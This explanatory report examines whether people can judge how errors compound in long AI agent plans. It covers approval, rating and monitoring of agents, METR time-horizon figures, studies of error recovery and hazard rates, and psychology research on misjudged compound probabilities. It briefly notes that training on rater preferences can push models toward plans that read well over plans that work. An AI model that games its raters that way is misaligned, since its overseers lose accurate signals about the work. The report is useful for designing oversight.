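# Can People Judge How Errors Compound in Long AI Agent Plans?

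## What it means to oversee an agent's plan

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running code, filling in forms and sending messages. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs the commands in that text, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers on agents and long tasks, calls this software the harness and reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks with a better harness.

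Agents now take on work with dozens or hundreds of steps, and usually a person is responsible for the result. That person, the overseer, may approve the agent's plan, rate it, or watch the agent carry it out. Each of these jobs involves predicting how a chain of steps will turn out when an early mistake can spoil what follows. Psychologists have decades of evidence that people forecast badly when quantities multiply or accumulate.

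### Plans and runs

An agent plan is the sequence of steps that an agent proposes to take, or is taking, towards a goal. Suppose a charity wants an agent to send its donors their tax receipts for the year. The agent might propose this:

1. Export the year's donations from the payment system.
2. Merge records that belong to the same donor.
3. Add up each donor's gifts.
4. Fill in a tax receipt for each donor.
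5. Email the receipts.
6. Delete the old donor list and keep the merged one.

Every line of the plan is sensible. The execution log looks quite different because it records the exact commands, their results and every change of course. At step 2, the log might show that the agent matched records by surname and postcode, reducing 4,000 records to 3,400. Most of the 600 removed records were real duplicates, but some belonged to parents and adult children at the same address. Their gifts are now combined on a single receipt, which step 5 sends to only one of them. Step 6 then deletes the list that would have made this mistake easy to fix.

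The charity's director could have read the plan carefully and still missed this, because the matching rule isn't in it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan "cannot catch a low-level argument error" (an argument is a setting that the agent passes to a command).

Chen and colleagues describe PIVOT, a system based on the observation that plans written before any contact with the working environment routinely break constraints that appear only during execution. Many agents therefore never write a full plan. They choose one action, look at the result and choose the next, so their overseer can review only the pending action and the log so far, rather than approve a complete plan at the outset.

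Requiring a full plan may have fewer drawbacks than this suggests. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues discuss, agents that wrote a complete plan and revised it when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned anew before each action, and they used a third to a half as much text. The tasks were well defined and involved data and software tools, so it is still unclear whether the result holds in less predictable settings.

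### Approving, rating and watching

A person approves a plan before the agent runs it, or approves a single consequential action before the agent takes it. The approver has to predict whether the steps will work together, how much damage a failure would do, and whether anyone could reverse it. If the agent asks only after it has taken an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

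Harness designers can choose when the agent pauses for approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists options that include pausing before every potentially consequential action and pausing only when the software detects a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. More pauses do not reliably improve safety. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) raises the problem that frequent or hurried requests can make reviews worse. If the agent had asked permission for every command, the charity's director would have seen the surname-and-postcode rule along with a few hundred harmless commands. By the time the rule appeared, the director might have been approving requests without reading them closely.

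Rating, by contrast, is used to train or evaluate a model. In the usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person compares two outputs and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The outputs can be whole plans, single steps or finished work.

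Comparing two plans is easier than approving one in that the rater only has to judge which would turn out better, not how likely either is to succeed. But a bad approval affects one run, whereas if raters consistently prefer plans that read well to plans that work, training will push the model towards plans that read well. Developers can avoid having to predict the outcome by running the plan and scoring the result. However, Chen and colleagues find across their survey that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and that researchers respond by adding scores for individual steps. A person or a model then has to judge those steps.

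A person who watches a run has more information than someone who reviews only the plan, but less time. The watcher must judge whether the run is going wrong and whether stepping in would improve it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) sets up a small version of this job, in which an AI model supervises an agent in a simulated back office. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor sees the task and everything the agent has done so far. It can let the agent proceed or replace the pending action with another. It gets one intervention per run, and it loses credit both for letting a mistake through and for breaking a run that was going to succeed. A supervisor would therefore do badly if it intervened at every doubt or if it never intervened.

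People may supervise several agents at once, so having a stop button is little evidence that they are supervising well. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how heavy their mental load is, and whether the system recovers.

In practice people mix these jobs. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) restricted agents before delegating to them, drafted plans jointly with them, monitored them as they worked and reviewed the results afterwards. Reviewing finished work can be hard too, but the reviewer can test a result instead of having to predict one.

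*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that humans cannot approve every action once agents' chains of actions grow long and complex. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and operators choose according to the risk and reversibility of the action. The broader research programme, scalable oversight, develops methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not reliably check unaided. Its main families are task decomposition, debate between AI systems, stepwise supervision, critiques written by AI assistants, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Most of these methods still depend on human judgement, usually of something smaller or better explained than the whole plan.

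### How long the tasks have become

An agent's time horizon, the usual measure of how much work it can take on, is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives this definition in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task, then fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

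The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons can be large. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Requiring the higher success rate shortened the task more than fivefold. Extending the same curve to 99% gives about half a minute, but that number is unreliable. In a January 2026 list of caveats, one of METR's authors estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take around 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task length, with almost no scoring errors.

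Despite its name, a time horizon of one day does not mean that the agent works for a day. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The measure also does not count the steps an overseer would have to read.

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The figure is presumably for METR's usual 50% success rate. Faisal gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, which would multiply the horizon by ten in a year. In January, METR's author defended a long-run trend of one doubling every six or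 seven months.

The update needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy to measure newer models well. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the older set, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, said the range was so wide because the benchmark had few very long tasks and the model could already do nearly all of it. The new set includes much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human completion times are estimates.

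That uncertainty seems to have little effect on the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

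Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. For recent models, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that reasonable alternatives can lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and can as much as double the 80% horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

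A bigger doubt concerns the kind of work in the task set. METR's original tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. On visual computer use, horizons have been 40 to 100 times shorter, according to METR's author. Ordinary work inside AI companies also looks harder than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart, and found the estimates 33 and 41 times too high at 80% success. Faisal gives Naam's real-world horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The multiples are rough because they depend on a conversion from other benchmark scores. Their direction agrees with OpenAI's own report that week that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than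 on METR's original suite.

The November update also included work that nobody can check quickly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent models reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason is that models are easiest to train on tasks where a computer can check success at once, such as coding and mathematics. METR has too few of these judgement tasks to establish a trend. Still, assessing a plan before anyone runs it is work of this kind, so an overseer cannot assume that an AI assistant that codes very well will assess plans equally well.

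Even a perfect horizon figure would leave most of the problem unsolved for someone deciding whether to approve a plan, because it is an average over many tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The overseer needs to know which of these groups the planned task belongs to. METR's author adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The same author expects that as agents need fewer interventions, their remaining failures will be more complex and take more human labour to fix.

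From those six lines, the charity's director needs to estimate how likely the plan is to fail and how bad the failure would be. The chance of failure depends on how reliable each step is and how the steps combine. The damage depends on compounding errors, which are errors whose effect on the final result grows because later steps depend on them, repeat them or add to them. If the agent catches a wrong merge at step 3, fixing it takes a few minutes, but if nobody catches it until after step 6, the charity loses its donor list. Can a person make both estimates from the plan without running it?

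## How errors compound over the steps of a plan

The charity's plan had six steps. Suppose instead that an agent has a 40-step plan to move a company's order records from an old database to a new one. The agent backs up the old database, creates the new tables, copies 30 tables across one at a time, converts dates and currencies, compares the totals, points the company's website at the new database and deletes the old one. An error in this plan can grow in four ways, and a reviewer has to estimate something different for each.

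### Four ways for an error to grow

In the simplest case, every step has to work. If the agent skips one table or points the website at the wrong address, the migration fails, even if the other 39 steps go well. Success is then a conjunctive event, meaning one that happens only if several other events all happen. To judge how likely it is, the reviewer has to combine the probabilities that each of the 40 steps will work.

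A single error can also multiply. Suppose the agent loads the customer table twice, so that every customer has two rows. When a later step joins the orders to the customers, each order appears twice. A second join to the customer table produces four copies of each order, and a third produces eight. The reviewer needs to know how many later steps will use the bad table and by what factor each one multiplies the error.

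Small faults build up if the agent doesn't fix all of them. Each copying step might leave 30 records in a file of exceptions because their format doesn't fit the new tables, and the agent might fix 20 of them before it moves on. The file would then grow by ten records a step and hold 300 after the thirtieth table, although no step went worse than any other. To foresee this, a reviewer has to compare how many faults each step adds with how many the agent fixes.

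Finally, corrections can cause new faults when feedback is delayed. Suppose the new database takes ten minutes to update its row counts. The agent copies the orders, sees too few, and copies the ones that seem to be missing again. When the count catches up, there are too many, so the agent deletes the surplus, sees no change yet, and deletes more. Each action is reasonable given the count the agent sees. A reviewer would have to work out how old the agent's information will be at each step, and which earlier corrections the count won't yet include.

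### When every step must succeed

Let p be the reliability of each step, meaning the probability that it succeeds given that the earlier steps did. The agent completes two steps with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability, the 40-step migration succeeds with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, so about one migration in three fails.

The same formula gives the longest plan that an agent can finish at a chosen success rate s. Taking logarithms of both sides of pⁿ = s gives n ln(p) = ln(s), so n = ln(s)/ln(p). At 99% reliability per step, the agent has about a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps and about an 80% chance of finishing 22.

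*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests understate progress. When p is close to 1, halving the failure rate roughly doubles the length of plan an agent can finish. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it raises the even-odds length from 69 steps to 693. High reliability is still hard to reach, because for the migration to succeed 99% of the time, its steps could fail only about once in 4,000.

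If each of a plan's n steps has reliability p, the probability that the whole plan succeeds is pⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as steps are added. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − pⁿ, which rises fastest at the start and then levels off. At 99% reliability, it is 33% over 40 steps, 55% over 80, 70% over 120 and 98% over 400. This is not exponential growth, although people sometimes describe errors in long plans that way. The number of duplicated orders does grow exponentially, because it doubles with every join. So evidence about how people judge exponential growth applies to the duplicated orders, but may not apply to the chance that something in the plan fails.

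Sinha and colleagues state that the formula simplifies by assuming that every step has the same reliability, independent of the others, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Multiplying the step reliabilities is always correct, because each one is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. But it may be wrong to use the same p for all 40 steps, or to measure p on isolated steps and apply it to a long plan.

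Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, give an example where multiplying the success rates of single steps clearly fails to predict the success of the whole task. An agent that controls a robot may reliably move one coloured block and yet fail completely when a task needs three such steps in a row. Even at 90% reliability, three steps should succeed 73% of the time, so the steps must have become harder in combination. In the more than 3,100 runs they collected on web, operating-system, robot and database tasks, bad planning and forgotten constraints came to dominate the failures as the tasks grew longer.

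### Repairs and shared mistakes

Agents correct some of their mistakes, which makes a long plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose the agent catches and fully repairs 80% of its errors before any later step depends on them. Then only one step in 500 does lasting harm, and the migration succeeds with probability 0.998⁴⁰, or about 0.92, instead of 0.67. The even-odds length rises fivefold, to about 346 steps.

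Measured repair rates are lower than that. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Two AI models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. At those rates, the migration's probability of success would be about 0.83 and 0.76, respectively. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

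These agents are no longer current. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9%, so today's agents presumably recover from a larger share.

Recovering from only some errors seemed to help little. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. This is roughly what one would expect if every step must succeed. However, runs with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, so they may have been harder to begin with.

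A repair also has to come in time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures from the first visible symptom back to the original error and found a median of five recorded hops between them. In one collection of failures, the median gap was five steps for an invented fact and 8.5 for a misread observation. In the migration, a gap of five steps could mean five more tables built on the error. The agents may already have the information they need to catch it. In 90% of the failed runs from one multi-agent system, Magentic-One, the record contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it.

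The order of the steps can determine whether an error can be repaired. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a database backup before it finishes transferring the data. Any error after that point is much harder to undo, even if the agent notices it at once.

The arithmetic so far has treated errors as independent, but one false belief can spoil many steps. For example, the agent might assume that the old database stores all times in UTC, when some tables use local time. In an extreme case, such a belief has a 1% chance of being false, and every step fails if it is false and succeeds if it is true. Each step is still 99% reliable, but the whole migration now succeeds 99% of the time instead of 67%. For the same reliability per step, errors that occur together spoil fewer plans but do much more damage to each plan they affect.

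Shared mistakes also make repairs less dependable. If an agent converts dates using a false assumption about how the old tables store times, it will find nothing wrong when it checks them using the same assumption. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and the agent still repairs 80% of its ordinary errors, the migration's chance of success falls from 0.92 to about 0.88. Further checks of the same kind cannot raise it above 0.95. A reviewer might do more good by finding out how the old tables store times than by rereading every copying step.

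*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an error can look like success. Its benchmark has agents look up values and fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan. In 1,074 of 1,350 runs, the agent declared the task done. In 393 of those, the grid held a wrong value even though the agent had received a confirmation message for it. The system had stored what the agent sent, and the message didn't indicate that the value was wrong. The benchmark's difficulty is adjustable, so this 37% rate is not an estimate for ordinary work.

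Pakhomov and colleagues then froze runs in which an agent had already entered a wrong value and handed them to a second model. When they added a truthful note about the mistake, the second model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% when they added an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, they rewrote the history to show the correct entry but left the wrong one in the grid. The second model then got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original history. Correcting the history can therefore make recovery harder if the error is still in the data.

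### Whether one mistake leads to more

An agent's reliability might also fall once something has gone wrong. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

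To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. The model was less accurate at turn 100 when more of those totals were wrong. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Larger models did better in long conversations, but their own past errors still made them less accurate.

Models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected. With reasoning on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to the old answers. A separate test in 2025 measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. The result about reasoning matters more now, since most current agents use reasoning models.

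Some kinds of earlier mistakes still make reasoning models less accurate. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check those solutions first. On competition mathematics, most of the openly available models did 10 to 20% worse than when they saw no earlier solutions. Their new solutions resembled the wrong ones in structure, and telling them that a solution was wrong didn't fully fix this. Stronger models lost much less. With one wrong solution, GPT-5 lost about six points on two sets of problems and almost nothing on two others, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about four.

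The two studies are compatible. In the running-total task, a model can redo the sum and ignore its old answers. Cheng and colleagues' models could see a failed attempt at the same problem they were solving, which is closer to the position of an agent retrying a failed step. Seeing repeated failures may be worse than seeing one. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models become more likely to repeat mistakes as earlier mistakes accumulate, and more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one.

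Self-conditioning can begin only after the first error, so it does not change the migration's 0.67 chance of running without errors. It lowers the chance that the agent recovers from an error, so it matters most for agents that would otherwise repair many of their mistakes.

When several agents work together, an error can also spread from one to the next. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted a single error in teams of AI agents and tracked the fraction of agents that adopted it. When agents passed work along a chain, the error advanced one stage at a time. In the paper's model, the spread depends on a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, a single error can spread rapidly through the team. The number of affected agents can therefore multiply, but it stops growing once all of them have accepted the error.

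### Whether the risk changes as a task goes on

The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. In the pⁿ formula the rate is constant, so step 35 is as risky as step 5. If the real rate fell during a task, an overseer could concentrate on the early steps, and if it rose, the late steps would need more attention.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failure per unit of task time, fitted METR's early time-horizon data about as well as METR's own curve. On this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Its 50% horizon is like a half-life, measured in the time a human would take to do the task. The model also predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR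 measured a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

In February 2026 Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, crediting Gus Hamilton, who had fitted the METR data with a Weibull distribution. This gives the probability of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/c)ᵏ), where c sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

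With k at 0.6, an agent that has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have about a 35% chance on a two-hour task, compared with the 25% that a constant rate predicts. But it would do worse on short tasks, with an 84% chance on six minutes of work instead of 93%. The curves differ much more at high reliability. Ord notes that the 99% horizon on the Weibull curve is one-twentieth as long as on METR's curve, and that we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

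*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that time-horizon data cannot support the conclusion that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task. Each task in the data has a single length, so the data compare short tasks with different, longer ones, not the early part of a task with the late part.

The hazard rate can seem to fall over the steps of a plan even when it is constant in every migration. Suppose half of all migrations are easy, with a failure rate of 0.2% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.8%, so the average starts at 1%. After 40 steps, 92% of the easy migrations are still on track but only 48% of the hard ones. Easy migrations now make up most of those still on track, which lowers the average failure rate to about 0.75% per step.

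Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that it applies to a wide range of time-horizon curves. Whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's type of curve is consistent with hazard rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Zhao also simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and varying difficulty. A Weibull fit to the results gave a k of 0.53, even lower than the 0.6 that had seemed to show a falling hazard rate.

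Running an agent several times on the same task helps separate the two explanations, because difficulty is the same for every run. But to learn about hazard rates from tasks of different lengths, we must also assume that the first 24 steps of a 48-step task are as hard as a 24-step task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

Zhao tested whether making a task longer affects accuracy on its early steps, using chains of small arithmetic steps with the same numbers for the shared steps at both lengths. When the task ended at step 24, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs. When the task continued to step 48, it got those same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800. Three further experiments also found lower accuracy on the shared steps when the task was longer. In one of them, which used another model, gpt-oss-20b, and compared 48 steps with 96, accuracy on the shared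 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points.

The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct intermediate value and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. Both models are small, and arithmetic is very different from agent work, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a database migration. Still, the experiments show that lengthening a task can lower reliability from the first half of the task onwards. A figure of 99% measured on short tasks could therefore be too high for a long plan.

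Zhao also reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that hazard rates decline within tasks. For several leading models, the estimates even suggested a rising rate. That interpretation depends on the prefix assumption, which failed in the experiments. The result also disappeared in the newer of METR's two data releases when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed.

If the first half of a migration goes well, an overseer can reasonably infer that the migration is probably one of the easier ones. But nothing in the data suggests that the agent has become more reliable along the way, and the last steps of this plan include deleting the old database.

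### What builds up without repair

Some of the clearest evidence that damage accumulates comes from document editing. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. They asked each model to make an edit and then reverse it. For example, the model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers could measure damage without writing reference answers.

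After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all models was 50%. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

The rate of damage fell as the edits accumulated. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content after the first two edits. If it had kept losing the same proportion every two edits, it would have preserved 56% after 20 edits, but it preserved 71.5%. In a longer test, the loss kept slowing but never stopped, and the score was below 60% after 100 edits. Part of the slowdown may occur for the same reason as the apparent fall in hazard rates, which is that the most fragile documents lose content early and the sturdier ones then account for more of what remains.

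The average also doesn't show how suddenly the damage occurred. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of it to round trips that each lost at least ten points. Many of the other round trips were nearly perfect, so a reviewer who spot-checked two or three edits could easily have seen only good work.

Each edit began in a fresh session, and nobody compared the result with the original along the way, so the experiment measures how damage accumulates when there is almost no chance of repair. The models date from early 2026 or before, and progress has been fast. The tested version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, was 16 months older than GPT 5.4 and preserved only 14.7% after 20 edits. Current models probably lose less than the three best models in the experiment did.

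In software, flaws can accumulate more slowly. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own code, and its structure deteriorated in 77% of runs. Better instructions produced cleaner code at the start but didn't stop the decline.

An agent's ability to recover from faults can let them pile up. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examined outdated lines in the files that tell coding agents how a project works. These lines caused extra work for the agents but had no visible effect on their success rates, so maintainers had little reason to correct them. In one case, Claude Sonnet searched an obsolete folder in 12 of 20 runs, even though the bug report named the right location. In all three cases, people had later edited the file and left the outdated line in place.

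### How far the premise holds

Current agents still fail more often on longer plans, but their failure rate per hour of human work has fallen sharply. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour. Recent models reportedly succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person about a working week. If the chance of failure is the same for each hour of human work, a 50% success rate over 40 hours means a failure rate of about 1.7% per hour, compared with 50% for the older model.

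Raising one step's reliability to the power of 40 underestimates a 40-step plan's chance of success when the agent can notice and undo its mistakes, as it often can with code that has good tests. It overestimates that chance when the length of the plan makes each step harder. A false belief that affects many steps can make the estimate too high or too low, and it also makes the agent's own checks less reliable.

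A better estimate for the migration would start from the steps whose errors the agent could neither notice nor reverse. These probably include converting times and deleting the old database. Copying a table probably doesn't count, because the agent can compare the copy with the original while the old database exists. If there are six such steps and each is 99% reliable, all six succeed about 94% of the time. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the 99% figure, which the company would have to measure on similar migrations.

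## Judging the chance that every step succeeds

When every step of a plan must work, the plan's success is a conjunctive event. Its failure is a disjunctive event, which happens if at least one of several events happens. The two probabilities add up to 1, so a reviewer should reach the same opinion of the plan whether they ask "Will everything work?" or "Will anything go wrong?" In experiments going back more than fifty years, people have tended to overestimate the chance that everything works and underestimate the chance that something goes wrong, and both mistakes make a plan look safer than it is.

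### Seven draws from a bag

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes one of the choices. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most people chose the seven draws, although the chance that all seven are red is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, slightly lower than the single draw's 0.5.

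If each draw is a step, this gamble is a seven-step plan in which each step is 90% reliable. The people who chose it behaved as if such a plan would probably work, but it would fail slightly more often than it would succeed.

Bar-Hillel also tested the disjunctive version, in which people could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles. The probability of winning that bet is 0.52, but most people preferred the single draw at 50%, again the worse bet. This result makes it unlikely that people chose the seven draws in the other gamble just because a longer game is more fun.

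Tversky and Kahneman explain both results by anchoring, starting from an available number and adjusting it too little. People who start from 90% overestimate the chance of seven successes in a row, and people who start from 10% underestimate the chance of at least one success. Tversky and Kahneman also applied this to planning. They argued that because a project such as developing a new product requires a series of things to go right, people will be too confident that it will succeed or finish on time.

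Many ordinary decisions have this structure. *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice* (Cohen, Chesnick and Haran, 1971) gives the example of a journey on which a traveller has to choose the right transport at each stage. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1972 follow-up by the same three researchers as evidence that people generally overestimate the probability of conjunctive events.

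Bar-Hillel's gambles show the direction of the error but not much about its size. Someone who thought the seven draws had a 51% chance of succeeding would make the same choice as someone who thought they had an 89% chance, and the choice lowered either person's chance of winning by only two percentage points. Researchers can measure how wrong people are only by asking them for a numerical estimate.

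### How far off the estimates are

Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, ran the later test that most resembles a step-by-step plan. Students saw a whisky production line with four independent steps. Some saw each step's chance of success and estimated the chance of an error-free bottle, while others saw each step's chance of error and estimated the chance of at least one error.

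Before any training, most students gave answers close to the average of the four steps' success rates. In one problem, the steps were 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% reliable. Their average is 95%, but all four succeed only 81% of the time. As in Bar-Hillel's gambles, students overestimated the chance that everything would work and underestimated the chance of an error.

The averaging and anchoring explanations are hard to tell apart when all the steps are equally reliable. The average of forty steps at 99% is 99%, and someone who anchors on a single step would also start at 99%.

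Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave students a harder task, in which they had to learn the probabilities from experience. The students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, then estimated the chance of getting both a particular kind of marble from one box and a particular kind from another. Their estimates were 18 percentage points too high on average. After they had seen twice as many draws, their estimates for single boxes were more accurate, but their estimates for pairs were still 17 points too high.

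Most of the students whose answers were consistent enough to analyse seemed to use a weighted average, with more weight on the less likely event. If one box has a 50% chance and the other an 80% chance, the correct answer is 40%. A weighted average with four-fifths of the weight on the smaller number gives 56%. A weighted average is never lower than the smaller probability.

For someone overseeing an agent, the more worrying result is that people did not improve with experience. A company could measure how reliably its agent completes each type of step and still be too optimistic about whole plans if its reviewers combine the figures in their heads.

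### Small risks repeated many times

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested that this was because people thought about one trip at a time. They estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. But over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of a fatal accident was about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 33%. The 40-step migration also has about a 33% chance of failing if each step is 99% reliable.

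Slovic and colleagues showed 79 people either the single-trip figures or the lifetime figures. Of the 41 people who saw the single-trip figures, 4 (10%) thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear one more often. A law requiring seat belts or air bags was supported by 54% of the single-trip group and 78% of the lifetime group.

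This is weak evidence about the effect of the figures themselves, because the single-trip group also read an argument that seat belts were unnecessary, while the lifetime group read one that they were important. The study also measured only what people said they would do. Still, an overseer who approves an agent's commands one at a time is in much the same position as the motorists. Each command is very likely to be harmless, and each one that goes well makes checking the next seem less worthwhile.

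The lifetime group didn't have to work out the total risk. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2010) describes a study in which Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990) asked people to do this for contraceptives. Only half the participants realised that the chance of avoiding pregnancy falls the longer a couple uses a method. The rest thought it would stay the same, rise, or go up and down. Many of those who knew it would fall underestimated how fast.

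Participants also failed to notice that a small difference in short-term risk can grow large over time. McCloy and colleagues give the example of two drugs with yearly side-effect risks of 1% and 3%. Over ten years, the risks rise to 10% and 26%. A reviewer could likewise treat 99% and 99.9% step reliability as equally good, although the higher figure raises the migration's chance of success from 67% to 96%.

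Doyle (1997) studied how people reach their answers. In one scenario, participants estimated the chance that a house with a 0.5% annual chance of damage from a natural hazard would be damaged over periods of up to 50 years. Most did a calculation instead of guessing, but it was almost always the wrong one. McCloy and colleagues report that only two participants used the correct method to estimate the chance of escaping damage, and none used it to estimate the chance of damage occurring at least once.

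Some of Doyle's participants gave the one-year risk for every period, which would put the risk over 50 years at 0.5%. The most common way to estimate the chance of at least one hit was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, which gives 25%. The correct answer is 22%, so multiplying overestimated the risk but came far closer than giving the one-year figure. With higher yearly risks, some people who multiplied reached probabilities above 100%.

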